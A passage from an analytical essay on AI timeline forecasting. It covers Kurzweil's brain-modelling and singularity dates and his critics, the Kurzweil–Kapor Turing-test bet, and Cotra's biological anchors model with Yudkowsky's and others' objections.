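Kurzweil's dates for the models varied a little. In his 2001 reply to Lanier, he thought it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's regions within thirty years, or by about 2031. In 2005 remarks reproduced in The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), he expected effective models of most of the brain in two decades, or by about 2025. In the 2007 talk, he expected simulations of every region by 2029.

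Kurzweil seems to have estimated the hardware and the brain science separately, as Bostrom did, and the nine years are the difference between the two dates. If the hardware had arrived five years late and neuroscience had stayed on schedule, the lag would have been four years. Adding nine years to someone else's hardware date is therefore a poor way to predict when the software will arrive.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) points out that Kurzweil's argument shows only that understanding of the brain grows quickly in some sense. He never measured that growth in years of work remaining or compared it with hardware growth. The biologist PZ Myers had made a similar complaint more bluntly in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), asking why Kurzweil didn't say five years or fifty, since he had no measure of how much neuroscientists knew, how much they needed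 to know or how fast they were learning it.

The formula for a hardware date shows why this matters. Applied to brain science from 2005, it becomes:

software date = 2005 + d × log₂(knowledge needed / knowledge in 2005)

Here d is the time it takes useful knowledge to double. A hardware forecaster can look up the present price and estimate how much hardware is needed, but for brain science Kurzweil gave only d.

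| Share of the needed knowledge available in 2005 | Complete if knowledge doubles every year | Complete if it doubles every three years |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 2015 | 2035 |
| One millionth | 2025 | 2065 |
| One billionth | 2035 | 2095 |

The calculation partly supports Kurzweil's forecast. If knowledge doubles every year, a thousandfold error in the starting point moves the date by only ten years, so a date near 2029 is reasonable for a wide range of starting points. But the doubling he observed was in scanner resolution and database size. A database can double because researchers have scanned twice as many people, without anyone understanding the brain twice as well.

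### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves criticized this step in "The Singularity Isn't Near", a 2011 article for *Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines their argument that human-level AI needs software, which people can obtain by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. They argued that science would have to accelerate enormously for people to understand the brain by 2045, because neuroscientists had only begun to understand it.

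They did not expect that acceleration, because of what they called the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they argue that the deeper scientists look into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it. Another passage, in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), applies this to neuroscience, where closer study keeps revealing more variation between neurons. If they are right, better scanners will add to the list of things to explain, and the remaining work may grow even as researchers make progress.

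They also doubted that a map of the brain would be enough. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports their analogy to a bird, in which someone with a complete diagram of its anatomy would still have to learn how the parts work together before simulating its flight.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen did not seem to have read the 2005 book and had cited only a 2001 essay. The book has a chapter of replies to critics, including those who thought software was stuck or the brain too complicated. He answers the complexity objection by arguing that a brain region can be simpler to describe than the neurons in it. In the 2007 talk he compared this to the pancreas, which is simpler to model than one of its cells. An engineer designing an artificial pancreas can copy how the organ regulates insulin without simulating everything inside each cell.

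The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the regions people use for abstract thought are as easy to summarise as the cerebellum. Steven Novella, a neurologist, discussed this in Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, a year before Allen and Greaves wrote. He noted that the part of the cortex that first receives visual signals is laid out as a grid matching the field of view, which helps explain why researchers had modelled it well. The regions that handle language and planning had no such simple layout, and nobody knew how a pattern of connections represents a word. Kurzweil's successful examples, movement and hearing, also come from the easier parts of the brain. They show that researchers can copy some regions, but they are a biased sample for predicting progress on the rest.

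Novella thought the genome project was a misleading comparison for the same reason. The last tenth of the genome was about as hard to read as the first, so faster machines sped up the work predictably. Understanding the brain might be more like speech recognition, where he thought each small gain in accuracy had taken more effort than the one before. He imagined that each 1% of progress is ten times harder than the previous 1%. If research tools double in power each year, a tenfold gain takes 3.3 years, so nine years would bring less than 3% of progress. His invented example shows that progress can be slow and steady even when tools improve exponentially.

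A complexity brake, even a severe one, would delay human-level AI only if AI depends on progress in brain science. Allen and Greaves allowed that the software could be built from scratch, and Kurzweil had told Lanier that reverse engineering the brain was not the only route. In 2007 he expected reverse engineering to be combined with general AI research. Having more than one route makes his date more robust, but his evidence about brain scanning then supports only part of the forecast.

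### What the genome measures

At a conference in 2010, Kurzweil gave another reason to think the brain's complexity was manageable. The human genome has three billion base pairs, which take about 800 million bytes to store. Much of it is repetitive, so he thought it would compress to about 50 million bytes, about half of which concerns the brain. At 25 bytes per line, those 25 million bytes make a million lines of code, far fewer than the trillions some of his critics imagined.

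Myers called the premise "utterly false" in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He argued that the genome supplies molecular tools rather than a design for the brain, which takes shape as billions of cells interact with one another and their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, which he estimated Kurzweil's scheme would compress to about 12 bytes. A programmer could learn almost nothing from those 12 bytes about what the protein does. Researchers had to discover by experiment that it affects other proteins and that together they help regulate how cells multiply.

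In his reply, which Myers quotes, Kurzweil corrected the press reports Myers had relied on. He had said that people would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one. He had used the genome only to set an upper limit on how much information the brain could contain before it interacts with its environment, not to work out how the brain functions. He added that the brain repeats its designs, with one module occurring about ten billion times in the cerebellum and a more complex one about a billion times in the cortex.

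Myers answered that a small seed does not limit the complexity of what grows from it if later steps keep adding information. Counting the transistors in an Intel processor does not measure the information in all the games and word processors that run on it. He accepted that the cortex repeats similar elements but said that their differences matter and that the genome doesn't specify them. Novella added that no brain exists before it interacts with an environment, since even the visual system needs visual input to develop properly.

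Myers is right that the genome doesn't limit the information in an adult brain. But Kurzweil did not need to reproduce an adult brain by hand. Like Moravec and Bostrom, he could start with a compact design and leave most of the detail to learning. However, the genome can be compact only because living cells interpret it, just as a one-line program can be short because it calls a huge library. Engineers would have to replace whatever the cells contribute.

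Even if the genome argument is right that a million lines would be enough, a forecaster can infer little about the date from the program's length. The software lag depends on how long people take to find the program, and, as McCarthy argued, even simple ideas can take centuries to discover.

### From 2029 to 2045

Kurzweil's singularity comes sixteen years after his date for human-level AI. He calculated it from the total computing power that people would manufacture. In the 2005 book he assumed that the world would spend $10¹² a year on computing by 2030, enough for a billion units at $1,000 each. With 10¹⁷ calculations per second from each unit, the yearly output is:

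10⁹ units × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second

Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ calculations per second each also make 10²⁶, so in the early 2030s the world would add the equivalent of all human brains every year. Kurzweil did not think this change was profound enough to count as the singularity. He chose 2045 because by the mid-2040s each unit would perform 10²⁶ calculations per second and the yearly output would be 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

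In Kurzweil's forecast, the sixteen years between 2029 and the singularity are a wait for more hardware to run software that already exists. This gap is therefore not a software lag in the sense used for the other forecasts. Faster hardware progress would shorten it, but would lengthen a software lag if the software arrived on a fixed date.

Kurzweil's choice of a billion times human capacity is also hard to justify. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not be disruptive when those of the mid-2040s would be. If he had chosen a million times instead, the singularity would have come about four years earlier at the book's growth rate. In his 2008 article, $1,000 of computing does not match all human brains until 2055, so the same reasoning would put the singularity ten years later.

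Kurzweil's own hardware figures suggest that a great deal would happen before 2045. In the 2008 article, he expected an average personal computer to equal 1,000 brains in 2029. Nine years of yearly doubling would produce this kind of hardware overhang, which Sandberg and Shulman expected to make the change abrupt. Kurzweil expected people to merge with the machines, with no clear line between the two, but that doesn't explain why abundant artificial minds would take sixteen years to transform the world.

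### The bet with Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each sit on it or send someone, and together they choose a third member with a middle position. The committee picks three judges and three people to compete against the computer. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text message for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The candidates may lie about their lives. To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

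1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. The judges rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank equals or exceeds that of at least two of the three people.

The bet demands much more than Turing's forecast, which was about five-minute conversations. The computer has to fool two of three judges after two-hour conversations. This makes the bet a better test of human-level AI, though it still covers only what a machine can do in text.

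The ranking condition may even be too hard. A computer so convincing that the judges could only guess at the rankings would meet it only about 56% of the time, because it has to do at least as well as most of the people. A test session consists of at least three trials, each with its own interviews and votes, and the general rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. If it had to pass all three, such a computer would fail more than 80% of the time on the ranking condition alone.

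Kapor's (2002) reasons in *Why I Think I Will Win* have little to do with computing power. He argued that people have bodies and feelings, and learn mainly from experience. Most of what they know about physical and emotional life is tacit, so a computer cannot learn it from scanned books. He could imagine a machine winning a quiz show, but not fooling a clever judge who asked about being human. He also doubted that processing information is all the brain does. Scientists had once compared the brain to a telephone switchboard, and he expected the comparison with a computer to be dropped too.

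Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, agreed that most experience isn't book learning and called this Kapor's most compelling argument. He answered that machines would have real or virtual bodies, talk with people and watch a vast amount of human interaction over the web. He expected emotion to be a main target of the effort to reverse engineer the brain. He argued that consciousness mattered to the bet only so far as it affects behaviour, since the judges see only behaviour. He thought the computer would need to exceed human intelligence to win, because it would have to invent a human life and defend it for two hours.

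Kurzweil also relied on his claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He wrote that the next thirty years would therefore bring as much progress as 140 years at the 2002 rate. That total applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the figure is about 100 years. Kapor's objection doesn't depend on the rate, since he thought researchers might be working from the wrong picture of the mind.

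The bet will show whether Kurzweil's date was right, but not whether his reasons for it were. He would win even if the program that passed the test had been built without brain scanning, and he could lose even if neuroscientists had modelled every brain region on time, because the programming could still run late. He has not accepted a weak pass as a win. In 2014 the organisers of an event in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by fooling a third of its judges in five-minute conversations. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, posted a transcript of it and expected many dubious claims before a machine really passed.

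## Biological anchors: software as a discount on computation, 2020 to 2022

Kurzweil had dated the hardware and the brain science separately. Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. She then asked when better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets would make that training affordable, so her forecast had no separate date for the software.

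In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) put the report online in September and asked readers not to share it widely, since its conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's official view and might contain errors. The report still became influential. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) notes that people were already using the report's results in AI governance, although probably few of them had read all 200-odd pages.

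### The model as a formula

The model has four quantities:

- R is the training compute that transformative AI would need with 2020 methods, in FLOP.
- A(t) is the gain from better algorithms since 2020. When A reaches 10, the same result takes a tenth of the computation.
- S(t) is the most that anyone will spend on one training run in year t, in dollars.
- C(t) is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys in year t.

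Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year in which:

S(t) × C(t) ≥ R / A(t)

Cotra expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years, so that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much each year, and to level off after a millionfold fall. She expected spending to rise fastest between 2020 and 2025, as companies scaled up their largest training runs, and then to double every two years, or grow 1.4 times a year, until a single run costs 1% of the largest country's yearly output. She based that ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. For the United States in 2021 it was $233 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*.

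Cotra did not know R, so she used several probability distributions for it and gave each a weight. The model's output is therefore a probability for each year:

P(affordable by year t) = Σ wᵢ × P(Rᵢ / Aᵢ(t) ≤ S(t) × C(t))

Here wᵢ is the weight on hypothesis i, and each hypothesis has its own rate of algorithmic progress.

Software progress brings the arrival date forward in this model, whereas Waltz's allowance for software pushed it back. Cotra's model allows for the software being hard, in which case R is very large. Her formula uses Grace's trade-off between hardware and software to forecast the arrival date.

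### What the anchors assume

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, derived R from biology in six ways, which she called anchors. Three describe a neural network roughly the size of a brain. She started from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and multiplied it by ten to allow for 2020 designs being less efficient than nature's. The network would perform 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, the time in which it takes in as much as a person does in one second, such as three or four words of text.

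She then estimated the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a network learns in training. The networks of 2020 typically performed 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they processed an input, and she thought between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second would be enough to match human speed. This gave a wide range centred on about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. The training compute is then:

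training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points the network needs to learn from. Cotra put α at about 0.8, so a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as much data. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse.

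A developer can judge a prediction of the next word almost at once, so H is about a second. If the task is learning a profession, the developer may have to wait months to see how well the network has done. Cotra considered values from one second to several years plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. She divided the range into short horizons (up to about 17 minutes), medium ones (up to about 12 days) and long ones (up to about 32 years).

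Her case for short horizons was that much useful work has quick feedback. To automate a telephone helpline, a company could train a network on internet text, then on call transcripts, and finally on customer ratings. Calls last a few minutes, and most of the training would go into producing sensible English, which needs even less context. She thought this approach could make more than 5% of paid work much more efficient or fully automatic.

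She argued that horizons could be long because transformative AI may need abilities that evolution took whole generations to test, especially the ability to learn new skills quickly. To train a network directly for this ability, a developer would have to let it spend months learning a skill, score the result, and repeat the process an enormous number of times.

Her median for the medium-horizon anchor, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, shows how large these numbers get. With a horizon of 3 × 10⁴ seconds, about one working day, it implies roughly 10¹⁴ data points:

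10¹⁶ × (3 × 10⁴) × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP

The network would have about three billion human lifetimes of experience. Most of the estimated computation comes from the assumption that machines learn far more slowly than people do, and very little comes from the size of the brain.

The genome anchor still assumes a model that takes about as much computation to run as the brain, but with only about 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome, and a long horizon for each data point. Kurzweil had used nearly the same byte count to argue that the brain's design is compact. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon build a network with so few parameters, since each would have to be used in millions of operations at every step.

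She also had some evidence against this anchor. Mice have about as much DNA as people, so the same reasoning should apply to a network a tenth the size of a mouse's brain. She thought a network that size might be enough to learn new video games as well as a person. Training it would have cost about $2 million, compared with $200 million for an ordinary network of the same size. Researchers had tried and failed to build such quick learners, which would be surprising if $2 million were enough.

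The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that a typical one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, which she estimated at 10⁴ FLOP/s. Together they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 10⁴¹ FLOP in 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution.

| Anchor | Weight | Median R with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Halving time of R | Largest total gain from algorithms |
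|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100 times |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100 times |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000 times |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000 times |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000 times |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000 times |
| None of these is enough | 10% | Above the evolution anchor | None | None |

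For the last row, Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century. She called this somewhat conservative.

The caps in the last column limit how long algorithmic progress can help. A thousandfold gain is about ten halvings, which take twenty years at two years each. If R fell at the full rate from 2020, it would reach its cap between about 2040 and 2053, depending on the anchor. After that, only cheaper chips and larger budgets could close the gap.

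AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP and around $1 million to train, or 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. If prices fell a millionfold, $233 billion would buy about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP. This would cover the long-horizon median if algorithms also improved 10,000-fold, but would be about 40 times too little for the evolution median even if they improved 100,000-fold. Economic growth would raise the budget and close part of that gap.

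Cotra chose the weights by judgement. She thought there was an 80% chance that the computation implied by the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, and could see how someone might put the chance at a third. The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020. His main criticism, in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, was that the approach mixed hypotheses, which he called "ecumenical". The anchors rest on conflicting assumptions about how machines learn, so averaging them is an odd way to find out which is right. The averaging may not have changed the forecast much. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so someone who kept only the medium-horizon anchor would get nearly the same date.

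### A child's worth of computation

The lifetime anchor is the closest heir to Moravec's view that software keeps pace with hardware. It assumes that a machine can learn about as efficiently as a child. If a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach full productivity, the calculation is:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

This anchor is only ten times the computation DeepMind used for AlphaStar. At AlphaStar's price per unit of computation, it would have cost about $10 million in 2020. A forecaster who took the anchor literally would have concluded that several companies could already afford transformative AI and that the software would arrive very soon.

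Cotra didn't take it literally, and raised the requirement about a thousandfold, mainly because existing systems learned much less efficiently than people. OpenAI had trained its language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. OpenAI Five, a program for the game Dota, had played for 200 lifetimes and AlphaStar for 10,000, and none of these systems was close to transforming the economy.

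Cotra gave other reasons for the factor of a thousand. Babies may inherit some knowledge of faces, objects and language that engineers would have to supply or train in. Her colleague Paul Christiano had also briefly compared human inventions with their natural counterparts, and found that the inventions typically took 10 to 1,000 times more energy to run and 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make. Cotra thought a lifetime's learning was more like making something than running it. She still called the factor somewhat arbitrary.

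She then lowered the probability of amounts of computation that companies could already afford. If 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP were enough, somebody would probably have noticed the enormous potential profits and paid for the computation. She ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and partly discounted everything up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, but hardly affected the other anchors. It helps explain why the lifetime median in the table is 10²⁸ and not 10²⁷.

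The argument from profits is reasonable, but it depends on companies knowing what a larger training run would produce. When Villa made a similar argument in 1998, Moravec answered that funders saw too little reason to pay. Cotra's deduction assumes that by 2020 they would have seen enough reason to do so.

By 2022 Google had trained the language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the unadjusted lifetime figure, and it was not transformative. This counts against a literal reading of the lifetime anchor, but it is only weak evidence against Cotra's own version, whose median is about 4,000 times higher.

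### Where the halving time came from

Cotra had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's other main components. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote, in a passage that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes at length.

Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* by Hernandez and Brown (2020). They used AlexNet, which had set a new standard for classifying images in 2012, as a fixed target. They rebuilt five or so later designs and trained each one only until it matched AlexNet's accuracy. The best design of 2019, EfficientNet-B0, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Across the six models they compared, the computation needed halved about every 16 months over seven years.

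They also gave a longer series from a different field. Between 1996 and 2017, the time commercial programs took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months.

Cotra's only other source was Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which she had not examined in detail. Grace wrote it largely before the boom in neural networks, and its results were hard to convert into a halving time. Christiano, who knew the work, told Cotra that it was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

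She lengthened these figures to 2 to 3 years for most anchors, on several grounds:

- The measured problems were narrow and had clear tests, so large groups of researchers could work directly on improving the score.
- Nobody had trained a transformative model, so nobody could measure progress towards a cheaper one. Any improvement would have to come indirectly, from work on image classifiers and language models.
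- A transformative model may need vision, language and movement together, and halving the total cost could require progress on all of them.

She added that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would want to adjust in the opposite direction. Their view was defensible, because by 2019 AlexNet's performance was an old and easy target, and the data are weak evidence of how quickly researchers reduce the computation needed for a difficult new ability. Her reasons for slowing the trend are sensible, but she had no measurement of how much to slow it. A 16-month halving time means an improvement of about 1.7 times a year, compared with only 1.3 to 1.4 times for a halving time of 2 to 3 years.

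### A gap of twelve orders of magnitude

A simplified calculation shows what the discount does. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP, and 10³⁵ is a little above the medium-horizon median, so suppose the gap is twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, closing the gap takes:

years = 12 / log₁₀(g)

| What grows | Yearly growth | Years needed | Date |
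|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and computing per dollar | 1.4 × 1.3 = 1.82 | 46 | About 2066 |
| Spending, computing per dollar and algorithms | 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.4 | 32 | About 2052 |

Algorithmic progress of 30% a year therefore brings the date forward by 14 years. By 2052, larger budgets account for 4.7 of the twelve orders of magnitude, and cheaper computing and better algorithms for about 3.7 each. With the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown measured, the date would be about 2045.

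The example greatly simplifies Cotra's model. It uses one requirement instead of seven weighted possibilities, and a single rate of algorithmic progress. It leaves out the jump in spending that she expected before 2025, which would make the date earlier, and the caps on algorithmic progress, which would make it later. With the medium-horizon cap, algorithms would stop improving in about 2046 after a thousandfold gain, and the gap would close in about 2055.

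The example therefore matches the full model's median of 2052 partly by luck. The model gives about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

At a price threshold of $100,000, Carlsmith's central figure gives a hardware date of about 2020, so the implied software lag is about thirty years, longer than Waltz's twenty or Kurzweil's nine. But Cotra's thirty years are mostly a wait for the money and chips to train a model, though running one would already be cheap. With a billion times more computing, Waltz might still have expected programmers to need twenty years, whereas in Cotra's model they could probably have started training.

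### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021 Yudkowsky published a long dialogue called *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, with the subtitle "The Trick That Never Works". He thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with more elaborate arithmetic. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Engineers and evolution usually solve the same problem by different means, and the resources they use can differ by many orders of magnitude.
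2. The computation in a brain, or in all of evolution, therefore doesn't tell us how much a particular AI method will need.
3. The method that first produces human-level AI may not exist yet, and nobody can estimate the needs of a method that nobody has invented.
4. Such methods arrive as new paradigms, which change the requirement suddenly and do not amount to a smooth yearly discount.
5. Researchers keep looking for new paradigms, so if the methods of 2020 would take until the 2050s, something else will probably work sooner.

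Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors* (2022), explains the first two steps with the example of a telescope. A telescope forms an image in the same way as the lens of an eye, but the two are otherwise so different that nobody would use one to predict the other. The same objection applies to the evolution anchor, because designing a program in a laboratory has little in common with natural selection among worms that eat one another.

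Christiano's comparison of inventions with nature is a partial answer, because it suggests that the differences are somewhat regular. An error of a few orders of magnitude also matters less than it seems to, since at the growth rate in the worked example each factor of ten moves the date by only 2.7 years. But Christiano's investigation was brief, and he compared finished inventions, so his results can't show how a first, clumsy version of a technology nobody has built will compare with its natural counterpart.

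The third step casts doubt on using the result as an arrival date, but not on R as Cotra defined it. R is the computation that transformative AI would need with the methods of 2020, which researchers already had and could study. If someone invents a far better method in 2030, the forecast could be decades too late even if R was correct.

Cotra distinguished steady, incremental improvement from breakthroughs that turn an impossible training run into a feasible one, but her halving times describe only the steady kind. In the worked example, a discovery that cut the requirement a thousandfold overnight would bring the date forward by eight years, and a millionfold cut would bring it forward by sixteen.

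Yudkowsky's fourth step is harder to judge, because a series of separate inventions can look like smooth progress. Hernandez and Brown compared six models with different designs, some of them quite novel, and the results still fell near a steady trend, which is some evidence for Cotra's treatment. But all six were neural networks that classified images, so the data can't show what happens when researchers move to a different kind of method. Aeroplanes were common by 1920, but nobody in 1900 could have built a working one by spending more on the flying machines of the day, so a yearly improvement in efficiency describes that change poorly.

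Like McCarthy, Yudkowsky believed that AI might need ideas whose arrival nobody could predict, but he still concluded that it would probably come before 2050. He reasoned that if scaling neural networks reaches human level quickly, AI comes early, and if it doesn't, researchers have thirty years to find something better. This is a good reason to move Cotra's date earlier, but it includes no rate of discovery, so it can't be used to calculate how much earlier. It also assumes that researchers can find a better paradigm within thirty years, while Solomonoff had allowed up to fifty for his theory.

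### Bounds, and Moravec's record

Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered the critique in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He thought most of it attacked assumptions that Cotra had explicitly not made about how people would develop transformative AI or how closely its arrival would follow her compute estimates. He still treated her work as the most important input to his views on timing, apart from his trust in other people's judgement.

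Karnofsky explained why in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, an essay for sceptics in general. He agreed that the method had most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out to him, but he valued it because it shows how far computing is likely to advance. Over a century, developers would go from having too little computation to run a human-sized model at all to having enough to meet even quite conservative estimates of what is needed. If something other than computation then held AI back, they would have strong incentives and several decades to deal with it.

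This is a weaker claim than a median of 2052, and easier to defend. New methods would not undermine it, since a laboratory would adopt one only if it worked better than the old method. Cotra's question also supports this reading, because training one giant model with old methods is an unusually brute-force way to build AI. Epoch AI calls the answer a "soft upper bound" for that reason.

The bound is soft because Cotra left a 10% chance that none of her anchors would be enough. A forecaster who accepts the bound can conclude that AI will probably come this century, but 2030 and 2070 both remain possible. Yudkowsky could also accept it, since he was arguing for an earlier date.

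Cotra had similar reservations. She suspected that the model overstated the chance of transformative AI by very early dates, because regulation or some other unexpected obstacle could delay a project that had enough computation. She also suspected that it understated the chance by late dates, because people would probably have found other routes to transformative AI by then.

Carl Shulman, who had questioned Legg's narrow range in 2009, defended the emphasis on hardware in a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue. He argued that over the history of AI, computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. When people tried to divide past progress between the two, hardware seemed to account for more of it, especially if one credits hardware with the software ideas that researchers found only because they had faster machines. He therefore thought forecasters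 should start by extrapolating the input that has changed most.

He also thought Moravec's method had held up fairly well. Computing had become cheaper more slowly than Moravec expected and AI was years behind his schedule, but the boom had come when researchers could use amounts of computation roughly in the range he had named. This matters because Yudkowsky had presented Moravec as a cautionary example. The timing supports a loose link between brain-scale computing and capable AI, but it doesn't show how loose the link is, and Moravec was forecasting human-level AI rather than an AI boom.

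Shulman's point about the past doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's point about the future, because hardware could explain most of the progress so far and a new idea could still account for the last step. But if researchers usually find new ideas, including new paradigms, after they get faster machines, a forecast based on computing power will capture some of the effect of those ideas.

### How few numbers carry the result

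The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected instead that Cotra's long discussion of brains and evolution hid how little of it affected the answer. He argued that if computing keeps getting cheaper at a steady exponential rate, developers will eventually be able to afford even a rerun of evolution, so the model was largely a restatement of the assumption that Moore's law continues.

Epoch AI's later *Projecting compute trends* gives him some support. It leaves out algorithmic progress, and its central projection for the largest training run passes the median requirements of all six anchors by 2080. Alexander found the objection less convincing. Every forecast assumes that some trends continue, and he thought it useful to work out the date they lead to.

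Nostalgebraist added, almost in passing, that Cotra's forecast for algorithmic progress deserved even less trust. She had based it mainly on one paper about image classifiers. He thought she had spent her time on the wrong things, though he didn't blame her for being open about how little of it she had spent on this forecast.

The worked example supports his point. The date moves from 2052 to about 2055 if R is ten times too low, but to 2066 if algorithms stop improving. An error in R counts only once, whereas growth rates apply again every year for decades. The rate at which hardware prices fall matters for the same reason. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, which compares Cotra's inputs with those of a 2022 forecasting tournament, finds that disagreement about how fast computing prices halve accounts for much of the difference in the output. Cotra thought her price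 forecasts were pretty unreliable after 2040, twelve years before the model's median date.

The uncertainty about R still matters because it is so large. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview about the draft, Cotra put the range at about 22 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to nearly sixty years at the growth rate in the example. The width of the forecast therefore depends largely on the anchors, and its centre largely on the growth rates.

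Cotra used broad distributions for R but single values for how quickly prices and algorithms improve. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that this made the model overconfident, and he also expected algorithms to improve faster than she had assumed. If A(t) had been a distribution that included a 16-month halving time, the model would have given more probability to the 2030s, even with the same central estimate.

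Epoch AI's *Direct approach* objects that the model is hard to test because it has many adjustable inputs and forecasts only the final arrival, with no earlier achievements to check it against. Cotra did offer one rough check. If her framework is right, the AI systems of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice. She thought this was not obviously inconsistent with what people saw. But there is no agreed way to compare a language model with a bee, so it would be hard for the framework to fail this test.

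### The revision to 2040

In August 2022, two years after the draft and before ChatGPT was released, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040. She wrote that she had changed her mind largely because she had thought more and talked with other people, and less because of events in the world.

She had begun to think that a less capable model might set off the larger transformation if it could do most of the work of AI research. Much of that work is programming, where feedback comes quickly. She also thought it more plausible that a network could become transformative without the long training episodes she had once expected it to need for learning new skills. Both changes favour the short-horizon anchor.

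At the worked example's rate of 2.4 times a year, the requirement would have to be about 30,000 times smaller to bring the date forward by twelve years. The short-horizon median is 3,000 times smaller than the medium-horizon one, which alone would bring it forward by a little over nine years. By this rough estimate, a different view of what the model has to learn could account for most of the revision, with no change in the speed of algorithmic progress.

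In two years, Cotra's revision cut the implied software lag at a threshold of $100,000 from about thirty years to about twenty, the same allowance that Waltz had made in 1988. She had no new measurement of the brain or faster chip to report, so the lag still depended heavily on judgement even after she had expressed it as an amount of computation.

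## When brain-scale hardware became affordable

Cotra revised an arrival date, but a software lag depends equally on the hardware date, which is now known for most of these forecasts. Most of them put the brain at 10¹⁴, 10¹⁵, 10¹⁶ or 10¹⁸ operations per second. Supercomputers have passed all four levels, but a $1,000 machine has passed at most two, depending on which operations are counted.

### The fastest supercomputers

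The TOP500 list has ranked supercomputers since 1993 by how fast they solve a large set of equations using 64-bit numbers (about 16 decimal digits). TOP500's *June 2005* (2005) lists IBM's BlueGene/L at 1.37 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is above the lowest level. Roadrunner reached 1.03 × 10¹⁵ in *June 2008* (2008), the K computer 1.05 × 10¹⁶ in *November 2011* (2011) and Frontier 1.10 × 10¹⁸ in *June 2022* (2022).

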